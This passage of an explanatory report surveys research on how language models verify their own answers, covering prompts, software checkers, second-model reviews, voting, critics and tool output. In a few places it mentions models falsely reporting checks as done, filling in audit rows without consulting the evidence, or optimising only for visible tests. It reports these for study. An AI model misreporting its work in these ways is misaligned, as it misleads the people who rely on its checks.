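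The result is encouraging, but the test favoured the prompt because every answer was wrong, so the model always had a real error to find. The experiment didn't test whether the same request would lead a model to invent a fault in a right answer. It also didn't include a plain "try again", which would probably have corrected some of the answers by chance. The prompt combined several instructions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from asking for the cause.

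The experiment shows that the two models could solve most of these problems, so their original checks had failed for some reason other than lack of ability.

### Chain-of-Verification

A checking procedure can tell the model what to look up and when. An early example comes from *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, by Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023). Suppose a user asks for politicians who were born in New York City. The method has four steps:

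1. The model drafts an answer: Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers each question separately, without seeing the draft. It says that Trump was born in New York City, Clinton in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and removes Clinton and Bloomberg.

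The third step, in which the model answers the questions, matters most. If the draft is in view, the model can repeat it, and the researchers found that answering the questions separately generally gave better results. A narrow question can also bring out a fact that the model didn't use when writing the list. In their tests, the method removed most of the wrong names from lists, but also some of the right ones.

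Self-checking can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. If a model has learned that Clinton was born in New York, it will give that answer in both the draft and the check. The method should therefore be more dependable when the answers are in a document. For line 47 of the invoice, the model could look up the quantity in the purchase order without seeing its earlier answer. It would find 10, whereas the invoice charges for 12.

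Ko and colleagues' work on web-search agents also suggests that procedures help more than reminders. An updated list of the evidence improved the agents' accuracy far more than a reminder to verify every condition.

### How wording changes a check

Small changes to a checking instruction may also matter. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that rewrote prompts for weaker models and tested each version. One task was to improve the instructions for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on school mathematics problems.

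The agent had included a step telling Llama to verify its answer. On one problem, Llama correctly calculated 40. When verifying, it reworked the problem with different logic, got 80 and changed its answer. The agent then added a warning to "carefully identify the specific error before changing your answer" if a recheck gave a different result. This version scored 90.8% on 500 questions.

Next, the agent told Llama to trust its step-by-step work and to change an answer only if it could point to a specific error. The score dropped to 88.0%. The agent asked for a specific error in both versions, but the first told Llama to look for one, while the second encouraged it to assume there wasn't one. In its notes, the agent concluded that telling Llama to trust its work had prevented valid corrections.

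That is a plausible explanation for very little evidence. The difference between the two scores is 14 questions. The version without either warning had scored 90.6%, so the better warning gained exactly one question. Llama's answers also vary by chance. For a score of about 90% on 500 questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores it is about 1.9 points, so a gap of 2.8 could easily be chance. (Using the same 500 questions for both versions should reduce the noise somewhat.) The agent had also tried about 20 versions by then, and the highest score among many is likely to be partly luck. On another task, running the same prompt a second time lowered its score by 4.2 points.

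A different instruction from the same project had a much larger effect. GPT-5 had to complete software tasks in a command-line window, and the agent's prompt included an instruction to find and read any test scripts before starting. Its success rate on 22 tasks, each attempted three times, rose from 34.8% with the original prompt to 63.6%. An earlier version of the prompt that added many rules had scored 33.3%.

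The scripts told GPT-5 exactly what its work had to do, so part of the gain came from a clearer goal and not from better checking. An agent that works only towards the tests may also neglect whatever they don't cover. Still, a gain this large is much harder to attribute to chance. The final prompt also scored 53.3% on 45 new tasks, compared with 35.6% for the original. Pointing a model to the right evidence probably matters more than perfecting the instruction to be careful.

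### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before finishing, and says that this "catches errors reliably", especially in coding and mathematics. Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Anthropic says this model already verifies its work well, and advises deleting verification instructions carried over from older prompts because they can make it check too much.

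OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise warns that GPT-6 Astra may test small coding changes more than necessary. It recommends completing the required checks, then repeating or widening them only if there are new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. It also includes a prompt telling the model not to settle for a partial solution to save time, effort or tokens. The two instructions are compatible because the limit on testing applies to work that is already finished.

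This advice goes out of date quickly. OpenAI had told developers that GPT-5.1 could be too concise to answer completely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* favours shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome. Anthropic removed over 80% of the built-in instructions in Claude Code for its more advanced models, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). An instruction that made an older model careful may only slow down its successor, so developers should retest their checking prompts whenever they change models.

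The recommendation to state criteria fits the evidence well. A criterion gives the model something to compare its answer with, which most of the reflections that Chen and colleagues studied lacked. The word "reliably" is harder to assess because Anthropic gives no error rates for the technique.

The exception for Opus 5 should be applied carefully, because a model can be good at testing its own code and still leave files unread, as Opus 5 often did in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews. An audit prompt should still list the files, even if the model is said to check its own work.

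For long lists, Anthropic recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. It also says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a detailed plan written by a person. An audit prompt can follow both recommendations by listing the items to cover and letting the model decide how to reason about each. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 doesn't discuss item-by-item lists.

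Anthropic also provides instructions for agents that handle payments or figures other people rely on. Under these instructions, Claude should report a check as done only if a tool result in the session showed it, and should disclose any required check it skipped. This addresses false reports more directly than a request to be thorough. But Anthropic points out that the instructions guide the model and don't enforce anything.

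### Two prompts for the invoice

A user might ask a model to check the 60-line invoice like this:

> Please check this invoice carefully. Double-check your work and make sure there are no mistakes.

A better prompt would be:

> Compare the attached invoice with the attached purchase order in a table with one row for each of the 60 invoice lines. In each row, copy the item, quantity and unit price from the invoice, then the same details from the purchase order with their page number. Multiply the invoice quantity by the unit price and compare the result with the line total. Only then enter a verdict: "match", "mismatch" or "not checked". If you can't find or read something, enter "not checked" and explain why. Never fill a gap in one document with a figure from the other. After row 60, look up the figures for each mismatch again. Change the verdict only if you can name the figure you misread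 or the calculation you got wrong. Finally, count the rows with each verdict. The three counts must add up to 60. If they do, stop.

The weak prompt doesn't specify what to compare the invoice with, so a model could just add up the line totals. The better prompt names the purchase order and the details to compare, so the check can catch the two extra units on line 47.

It also asks for one row per invoice line, which makes skipped lines easy to spot, whereas the weak prompt allows a one-sentence verdict on the whole invoice.

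The verdict comes last in each row so that the model doesn't give one before copying the figures. Once it has copied 12 from the invoice and 10 from the purchase order, the mismatched numbers are in its context when it generates the verdict.

The prompt "Make sure there are no mistakes" could give the impression that the user wants a clean result. A better prompt lets the model finish the job honestly even when it can't check everything. If a page of the purchase order is missing, for example, the model can mark lines 41 to 60 as "not checked".

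"Double-check your work" gives no guidance on what to do if the second result differs from the first. The better prompt has the model reread the documents and identify a specific error before changing a verdict. This follows the more successful wording in Li and colleagues' search, which is only slight evidence for it. Rechecking the mismatches should remove some false alarms, but it won't find errors in rows that the model has marked as matches. For a high-value invoice, the user could start a new conversation and have the model compare the documents again without seeing the first table, as in Chain-of-Verification.

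The last difference is the stopping rule. The check is finished when the model has marked each of the 60 rows as a match or a mismatch and rechecked the mismatches, so there is no reason to stop at row 20 or keep going over the same figures.

Nobody has tested this exact prompt, and a model could still fill in a row without looking at the purchase order. The page numbers make that easier to catch, because a reviewer can pick a few rows marked "match" and check whether the figures are on the pages listed.

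## Checks made by software, by other models or by repeated votes

A prompt that asks a model to check something can't make it do so. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tested a program that steps in when the model skips a check. The model, Qwen3-32B, read a small table and had to say whether exactly one of five candidates met the conditions. One value that could change the answer was missing. Under the instructions, a missing value was unknown, the model was not to assume anything, and it could reveal the value with a single tool call.

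In 21 of 64 cases, the model named a candidate without making the tool call. Ten of these answers were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The program caught all 21 without access to the correct answers. It tried every value the missing entry could have. If different values led to different answers, it treated a definite answer as unsupported, made the call itself and gave the model the result. The model then corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 correct ones, which raised its total from 54 correct answers to 64.

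Bronder then tested whether the evidence or just the extra turn made the difference. In a later set of 512 responses, Qwen made 33 unsupported claims. Bronder restarted the model from the point just after each claim and gave it one of three tool results, which differed by a single character. When the result ruled out the claim, the model withdrew it in all 33 cases. When the result supported the claim, the model kept it every time. A result with no information changed nothing. This fits the evidence that asking a model to double-check does little unless it also gets something new to check against.

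In one case, Qwen wrote in its working text that the missing value could matter. It still ruled out a candidate because the value couldn't be confirmed, which treats "unknown" as "no".

In a separate run, Google's Gemma 4 made the call in all 512 responses, so there was nothing to correct. A value was missing every time, so the run doesn't show whether Gemma also makes the call when no value is missing.

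Bronder tested two models on a local machine with artificial tasks, so the results don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Even for Qwen, the share of unsupported answers ranged from about 5% to 33% between experiments. The program's task was also easy, because the table labelled the missing value. In most questions, nobody has marked what the model needs to look up. An invoice is closer to the artificial tasks, since a program can count its 60 lines and require a look-up in the purchase order for each.

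### Checking algebra while the model writes

Software can also check a model's claims before the answer is finished. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a checker for algebra. The program picks out each equation as the model completes it, substitutes the same numbers for the letters on both sides, and compares the results. This takes about a fortieth of a second on an ordinary processor, and the model keeps writing while the check runs.

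If the two sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line. It then adds a remark beginning with "Wait" that gives the two conflicting values and an instruction to redo the step. The remark doesn't include the right answer. The program interrupts at most three times per problem.

Elimelech and colleagues gave three models 2,700 problems, five times each, with and without the checker.

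| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% |

With the checker, Qwen3-30B gave about 15% fewer wrong answers. The number of problems it got right on all five attempts rose from 796 to 958. About 82% of its gain came from problems it had previously solved on some attempts but not others, so the checker mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

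The checker's remark probably works better than the "wait" that reasoning models write on their own, because it contains two numbers that don't match and arrives before the model has used the mistake in later steps.

Many of the interruptions weren't necessary. Without the checker's help, 37.6% of Qwen3-30B's answers were wrong, and the checker would have flagged at most 72% of those, or about 27% of all answers. But it would have flagged more than half of all answers, so at least a quarter of all answers must have contained a flagged line and still ended up right. Sometimes the model would have recovered without help. In other cases the flag may have been a mistake, because an equation can hold under the problem's assumptions and fail for the numbers the program tries. The needless interruptions can't have done much harm, since accuracy still rose by 10 points among flagged answers and redoing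 a line of algebra takes little computation.

The checker tests whether an equation is true, but not whether it belongs in the solution. It would accept $6 \times 3! \times 5! = 4{,}320$, the wrong line from the bookshelf problem, because the two sides are equal.

### Reviews by a second model

Tutorials and audit reports contain few equations, so developers often have a model review them instead. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared models' reviews of their own work with reviews by other models.

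Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. It then reviewed them in four arrangements: in the same conversation, a second time in the same conversation, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the finished piece. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the same pieces, each with and without the original request. Every piece went through each of the ten arrangements three times, making 900 reviews. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and wording.

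No other model did significantly better on its own than Claude in a new session. But one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64.

The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of the 145 errors, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82. The matching program may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it compared their wording with Korean descriptions and Claude had written 20 of the 30 reviews in English.

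The two models' blind spots overlapped too. Claude found 56 errors in its half of the mixed pair and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If finding an error by one model had made it neither more nor less likely that the other would find it, we would expect about

$$\frac{56 \times 64}{150} \approx 24$$

in common. Both models missed 65 errors, where independence would give about 54.

### Sorting the findings

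Most of the findings were false alarms, whichever model did the reviewing.

| Reviewer | Matched a planted error | False alarms | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (four arrangements) | 374 | 1,106 | 25% |
| Other models (six arrangements) | 771 | 1,988 | 28% |

The totals aren't comparable, because the other models did more reviews. A "false alarm" means a finding that matched no planted error, so some may be real mistakes that Claude made while writing. Song didn't check them by hand.

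The average review listed about five findings, of which one or two matched a planted error. Nothing distinguishes the correct findings from the rest, so a person has to investigate all five. If each takes ten minutes, that is 50 minutes per piece, and more than three of the five planted errors still remain.

The reviewing models labelled findings by severity, but the labels help only a little. If a person read only the findings labelled major or critical, one in three would match a planted error, but the person would miss 30% of the correct findings.

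Readers need outside knowledge to dismiss some false alarms. A rough keyword search suggests that about 9% of the false alarms raised by other models came from gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge. Most were incorrect reports that a tool or feature didn't exist, which a reader unfamiliar with the product would have to look up.

A false alarm from the algebra checker uses a few of the model's tokens, while one from a reviewing model takes up several minutes of a person's time. A reviewer can reduce that time by giving its evidence. "Line 47 may contain an error" could take ten minutes to investigate, but "Line 47 charges for 12 units, but page 3 of the order lists 10" takes a few seconds.

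### Voting on small steps

With voting, the system picks an answer by itself, so nobody has to sort through a list of findings. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

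The system prompted a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the method for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system sent the same prompt several times and accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It also discarded replies that were very long or in the wrong format, since these tended to contain errors. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

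Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, there is only one competing wrong answer, and an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win. The chance that the right answer wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

This is because flipping every vote in a sequence where the right answer wins produces a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the two answers' overall chances of winning.

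If $p = 0.9$ and $k = 3$, the right answer is $9^3 = 729$ times as likely to win as the wrong one. Its chance is

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{729}} = \frac{729}{730} \approx 99.9\%$$

A model that judged each line of a 60-line invoice correctly 90% of the time would get all 60 right in a single pass only about 0.2% of the time ($0.9^{60}$). Voting on each line would raise that to about 92%.

The lead needed grows slowly with the length of the task. For a 95% chance of a flawless result at this accuracy, a task of 60 steps needs a lead of four votes, and a task of a million steps needs a lead of eight.

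### When the voters share a mistake

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that each vote is a fresh chance to be right. Suppose instead that 4% of the invoice lines are badly printed. On those lines each vote is right 30% of the time, and on the rest it is right 92.5% of the time. Average accuracy is still 90%, but with a lead of three votes, the right answer wins on only 7% of the badly printed lines. Overall accuracy per line is

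$$0.96 \times 0.9995 + 0.04 \times 0.073 \approx 96.2\%$$

instead of 99.9%, and the chance of a flawless invoice falls from 92% to about 10%. More votes wouldn't help. On the badly printed lines the wrong answer is the more likely one, so a larger lead only makes it more certain to win. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that a shared cause of error puts a limit on what voting can achieve exactly when it can push the voters' accuracy below chance.

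The million-step run came close to this problem at move 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. In both printed examples of wrong answers, the model misread the same peg, taking the bottom disk (number 14) for the top one (number 2). It therefore chose the same illegal move both times, but wrote the resulting position differently. Votes counted together only if they matched exactly, so the shared mistake was split between two candidates, which may have helped the right answer win.

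Using different models doesn't remove shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, yet the models that got a question wrong picked the same one 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, because the vote also counted the weakest models equally with the strongest. It still beat the average model, which got about 75%.

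A test of stronger models gives a cleaner comparison. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better. On average they were right 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right in

$$0.92^3 + 3 \times 0.92^2 \times 0.08 \approx 98\%$$

of cases. The actual figure was 93.3%, hardly better than one judge alone. The three made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, because their errors were about as closely related as those of models from the same company. Among weaker models, ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

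Agreement is most informative when wrong answers tend to differ from one another, because any one wrong answer is then less likely to win a majority. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer. The votes alone can't distinguish such an error from a correct unanimous answer, so detecting it requires evidence from outside the vote.

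### Solving, criticising and revising

Voting works best when a task breaks into small steps with short answers that a program can compare. Two correct proofs of a theorem may not share a single sentence. For mathematical arguments, developers can instead use a loop in which a model writes a solution, a critic looks for errors, and the model tries again. Elimelech and colleagues describe an example from 2025, MATH-VF, by Zhou and Zhang. On the bookshelf problem, it could work like this:

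1. A model writes a complete solution, which says that the two groups of books can stand in six different orders.
2. A formaliser, also built on a language model, turns the statements in the solution into precise mathematical notation.
3. A critic with access to software tools checks the statements one at a time. It works out that two groups can stand in only two orders.
4. The critic's feedback goes back to the model, which writes a new solution.

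The algebra checker would miss this error, but the critic can catch it because the critic examines what the solution claims as well as whether the two sides of an equation match. However, if the formaliser misstates a claim, the critic checks the wrong claim.

A critic can easily overlook one bad step in a long proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a critic that examines the whole solution, then splits it in two and examines each part, and keeps splitting until the parts are too small to divide. Reading the whole can expose a flaw in the overall argument, while reading the small parts focuses the critic on single claims. The aim is to find at least one serious error in any faulty solution. The possible errors it flags then need validation, since such a wide search is likely to produce false alarms too.

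Locating an error precisely is hard even for people. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), agreement between pairs of annotators was 0.93 on whether a solution's final answer was right, but only 0.43 on which step first went wrong. A critic may therefore correctly reject a solution but point the model to the wrong step.

How much is a critic's approval worth? Suppose it approves a share $\beta$ of correct solutions and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones. Aksu shows that its approval multiplies the odds that a solution is correct:

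$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct, and a critic approves 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the approved solutions are then correct. Also requiring approval from a second critic of the same quality would raise this to about 95% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but would add nothing if it approved exactly the same solutions.

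If the model revises a faulty step only by rewording it, as Qwen3-8B often did, the critic may accept the new version.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In a computer-checked proof, $\alpha$ is practically zero. A person or model writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker rejects the proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Fluent wording has no effect on the result. A model asked to prove one of MathArena's false theorems might convince a human reader, but a sound checker would not accept its proof.

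Such a strict check is also useful during training and while the model is still working. Elimelech and colleagues cite two systems, DeepSeek-Prover and AlphaProof, that use formal verification both to train a model and to guide it towards a proof.

The checker can't judge whether the formal theorem means what the mathematician intended. If the translation leaves out part of the claim, the result may be a valid proof of an easier theorem, so someone who understands both versions still has to compare them. Logic also can't establish how many units a company ordered. A program can prove that 12 times the unit price equals the line total, but finding that the company ordered 10 requires reading the purchase order, usually through a tool.

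### Misleading output from tools

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a historical-archive research assistant used by the Pilsudski Institute in New York. One of its tools searched for documents by date and returned at most 20. For 1920, the archive had 4,772 matching documents, but the tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)", so an agent reading it had no way to detect the other 4,752.

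Jeffries took four kinds of unclear output from this system and wrote a clearer version of each. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then answered questions using either the original or the clearer version. The search results were the same in both, so only the wording differed. The table shows how often the answers made claims that were false or that the evidence couldn't support.

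| What the unclear output left out | Unclear wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had searched only part of a long text | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

The unclear wording also misled other models that checked the answers. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool's output supported it. For the first three kinds of problem, the models accepted the false answers all 90 times when the wording was unclear and rejected them all 90 times when it was clear.

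Asking verifiers a more demanding question didn't help unless they also had better evidence. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written and asked the verifiers whether each was "correct" instead of "supported". They still accepted 98%. When they also received the missing facts, they accepted none. When they received the facts but were asked whether each answer was "supported", they accepted 61%, since a verifier can reasonably call an answer supported if it matches the output the agent saw.

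A program that compares an agent's claims with its tool log would have the same problem, because these answers agree with the log. Voting would have it too. If a tool reads the first 50 lines of a 60-line invoice and prints "50 lines found", an agent can check all 50, a second model can confirm its work, and every voter can agree, even though none of them has seen the last ten lines. Printing "lines 1–50 of 60" instead would prevent this.

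Clear labels helped little with the fourth kind of problem. When users asked for the number of a scanned page and the output contained only a document number, agents usually gave them the document number. Nearly every document number in the archive was also the number of some unrelated scan, so the mistake produced a working link to the wrong page. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction between the two kinds of number, for example by validating each number before using it.

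These figures don't show how often tools mislead agents in practice. Jeffries built the cases around known defects in one system, and the agents couldn't run another search. Some of the clear versions also told the agent what not to claim, so the improvement didn't come only from supplying the missing facts.

Finding such defects may be fairly easy, though. Jeffries asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to compare the text each tool prints with what its code does. In an old copy of the archive's system, the agents found the two known defects that were still present and 12 others. The same prompt revealed a defect in each of two widely used open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and OpenClaw's maintainers have accepted the fix.

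## What checking costs, and when it lowers accuracy

A second look at an answer can correct a mistake or spoil a right answer, and either way it takes time and tokens. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right. Let $f$ be the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that the second look makes right, and $h$ the flip rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy after the second look is

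$$a + (1-a)f - ah$$

so the second look raises accuracy only if

$$h < \frac{(1-a)f}{a}$$

Suppose checking corrects half of the wrong answers. If 60% of first answers are right, checking raises accuracy as long as it changes fewer than about 33% of those right answers to wrong ones. If 95.7% are right, the limit drops to about 2.2%, because there are about 22 right answers for every wrong one.

### Unfinished answers and finished ones

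In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) counted fixes and flips for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on school word problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems (MATH500) and multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonsenseQA). The model had up to 4,096 tokens for its first attempt and up to 4,096 more for the check. During the check, it had to test its answer in at least two ways, such as substituting it back into the problem or solving the problem another way, and was to change the answer only if a test failed.

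Dip and colleagues report fixes and flips as shares of all questions. The table converts them into the rates in the formula.

| Questions | Right before | Fix rate | Flip rate | Flip rate at which checking stops paying | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.0% | 46% | 3.7% | 32% | 75.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 72.3% |
| GSM8K, finished attempts | 95.7% | at most 5% | 1.1–1.3% | at most 0.2% | 94.6% |
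| GSM8K, cut-off attempts | 15.8% | 44–52% | too few to estimate | none | 52.6% |

On the finished GSM8K attempts, the check changed only about one right answer in 80 to a wrong one, but it still lowered accuracy because it fixed almost none of the wrong answers. That rate of new errors would have been acceptable if the check had fixed half of the wrong answers. Dip and colleagues read the records and found cases in which the first attempt and the check shared a misconception. They also found cases in which the model changed a right answer after inventing an error or reinterpreting the question.

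The cut-off attempts were the 38 out of 1,319 that reached the token limit before finishing. Only six had the right answer before the check, and 20 did after it. A check that fixes more than about a fifth of the wrong answers can't lower accuracy here, even if it flips all six right ones. The sample is tiny, but the same pattern appears on a larger scale in MATH500, where 45% of first attempts hit the limit and checking raised their accuracy from 11.9% to 48.7%.

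Much of that gain probably came from letting the model write more. When Dip and colleagues simply had the model continue its cut-off MATH500 attempts and review its work as it went, accuracy rose to 43.0%. The specific tests added about six points to that.

### Choosing which answers to check

If checking helps unfinished answers and harms finished ones, a system should check only the unfinished ones. To build such a system, Dip and colleagues ran the check on 2,000 training problems and recorded each time it turned a wrong answer into a right one. They then trained a small program, called a gate, to predict when the check would do this.

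The gate has no access to the correct answer. Its simplest version computes a score from rough estimates of the problem's difficulty and from data the system already records, such as whether the attempt finished or hit the limit, how many tokens it used, and whether the system needed an extra call to extract a final answer. The system runs the check only if the score is above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on problems held out of the gate's training, and kept it fixed for the final tests.

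They also built gates from small language models that read the problem and the attempt. The best one, used in the table below, scored only 0.4 points higher than the simple version on MATH500 and the same on GSM8K.

| Method | MATH500 correct | Tokens per question | GSM8K correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, 4,096-token limit | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
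| Check the answers the gate selects | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| First attempt, 8,192-token limit | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

The gate selected 48% of the MATH500 answers for checking but only 3% of the GSM8K answers. With the gate, accuracy on the finished GSM8K attempts stayed at 95.7%, and no right answer in the whole test became wrong. Checking every answer more than doubled the compute used on GSM8K without improving overall accuracy, because it corrected some answers among the cut-off attempts but made just as many right answers wrong among the finished ones.

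But the most efficient way to reach the higher accuracy was to raise the token limit on the model's first attempt. On GSM8K, the model used slightly fewer tokens with the higher limit than with the lower one, because fewer attempts hit the limit and needed an extra call. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend setting the first attempt's limit properly before adding any checks.

The gate works mainly by recognising unfinished attempts. It helps much less when an answer is complete and confident but wrong, which is the usual problem in an audit. Signs of unfinished work are still worth looking for in an audit, because a program can find missing rows in an invoice report with very little computation, and those rows are where another look is most likely to help.

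### Revising an answer or trying again

A model that criticises and rewrites its answer produces several times as much text, so the fair comparison is with another use of the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compares such methods with repeated sampling, in which the model answers the question several times and the most common answer is used.

Mirzaei tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 150 questions from each of two mathematics tests. For each method, Mirzaei counted every token the model generated, including its criticisms, and worked out how accurate repeated sampling would be with the same number of tokens. The table gives the results for the largest model on the harder test.

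| Method | Correct | Tokens per question | Repeated sampling at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 66.7% | 543 | 67.9% |
| Three rounds of criticism and rewriting | 66.7% | 2,627 | 73.0% |
| Three rounds of reflecting and retrying | 63.3% | 3,206 | 73.5% |
| Eight attempts, with the model choosing the best | 71.3% | 4,335 | 73.7% |

Criticising and rewriting an answer took nearly five times the resources of a single attempt. The score stayed the same in five of the six combinations of model and test, and fell in the sixth.

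No method was reliably better than repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten comparisons the other method was reliably worse, and two of those results held under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. Repeated sampling did better in all 18 comparisons where a model had to rewrite or choose among its own answers, though some of the differences were small.

Letting the model choose among its own attempts became less harmful as the models grew. With the smallest model, taking the most common of the eight answers beat the model's choice by 8 and 11 points on the two tests. With the largest, the difference was 2 points or less and could have been due to chance. The largest model usually chose the most common answer. When it chose a different one and one of the two was right, the most common answer was usually the right one.

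Some methods let the model decide whether to try again. In one of them, the model checks its answer and retries only if it marks the answer wrong. The smallest model marked all 300 of its answers right, although about a quarter of those on the easier test and more than half on the harder one were wrong. The method looked efficient because the model never retried. Mirzaei recommends that anyone testing such a method report how often the optional step runs.

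These are small, old models, and today's leading models may not judge their own answers as badly. The tasks also suit repeated sampling, because their short answers are easy to compare. None of these methods gave the model new evidence, so the results are a reason to avoid unaided self-criticism, but not a reason to avoid looking up the purchase order.

Counting tokens alone also makes revision look better than it is, because it ignores time. A system can run eight attempts at once, but each round of criticism can start only after the previous one finishes.

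### Stopping needless checks

Reasoning models check their work during and after an attempt, and most of these checks only confirm what the model has already worked out. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the unnecessary checks and keep the rest.

A small program recognises the opening sentence of each new check and finds the 30 most similar checks in a collection of about 10,000 earlier ones from the model's working text. GPT-5 had labelled each check in the collection according to whether it found an error. If more than 80% of the 30 found nothing, the program inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking and that the model should go on to the next step. The model can still change its overall approach to the problem.

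| Model | Shorter reasoning, needless checks removed | Change in accuracy | Shorter reasoning, all checks removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | +0.5 points | 11.4% | −1.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.8% | −0.9 points | 11.0% | −2.5 points |
| QwQ-32B | 8.9% | +0.6 points | 12.7% | −1.7 points |

The averages cover five mathematics tests, and changes on individual tests ranged from a 2.9-point drop to a 4.2-point gain, so the small average changes from selective removal may be due to chance. Removing every check lowered average accuracy for all three models.

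Removing all the checks, rather than only selected ones, shortened the reasoning by only another 3–4% of its original length and lowered accuracy by about two points. So a few of the checks were useful, even though most found nothing. A developer who counted only how often checks change an answer might remove them all.

Cutting out needless checking also saved only a little, less than a tenth of the reasoning tokens in these models. Turning off reasoning altogether would save far more, but it could also do much greater harm.

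### Speed settings in products

For most people, the developer decides how much a model should check by setting the default reasoning effort and giving it hidden instructions about length.

More effort usually helps when the task involves finding and combining evidence. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave small models 18 documents, only two of which contained the facts needed for the answer. Models answering directly often missed a fact because of its position among the documents, and telling them which two documents to use raised accuracy by up to 11.5 points for the worst positions. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B did about as well with all 18 documents as with only the two relevant ones.

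Reasoning made two models worse at Burkert and colleagues' proofreading test, and in *Humanity's First Exam* it helped much less with pictures than with text. A user choosing an effort setting for an audit should therefore try it on a few documents with known errors.

Asking for a short answer can make a model less accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with neutral instructions and with instructions such as "Answer the question briefly". On questions that invited misinformation, some based on satirical news, 11 models did significantly worse when told to be brief. The largest drop was about 20%.

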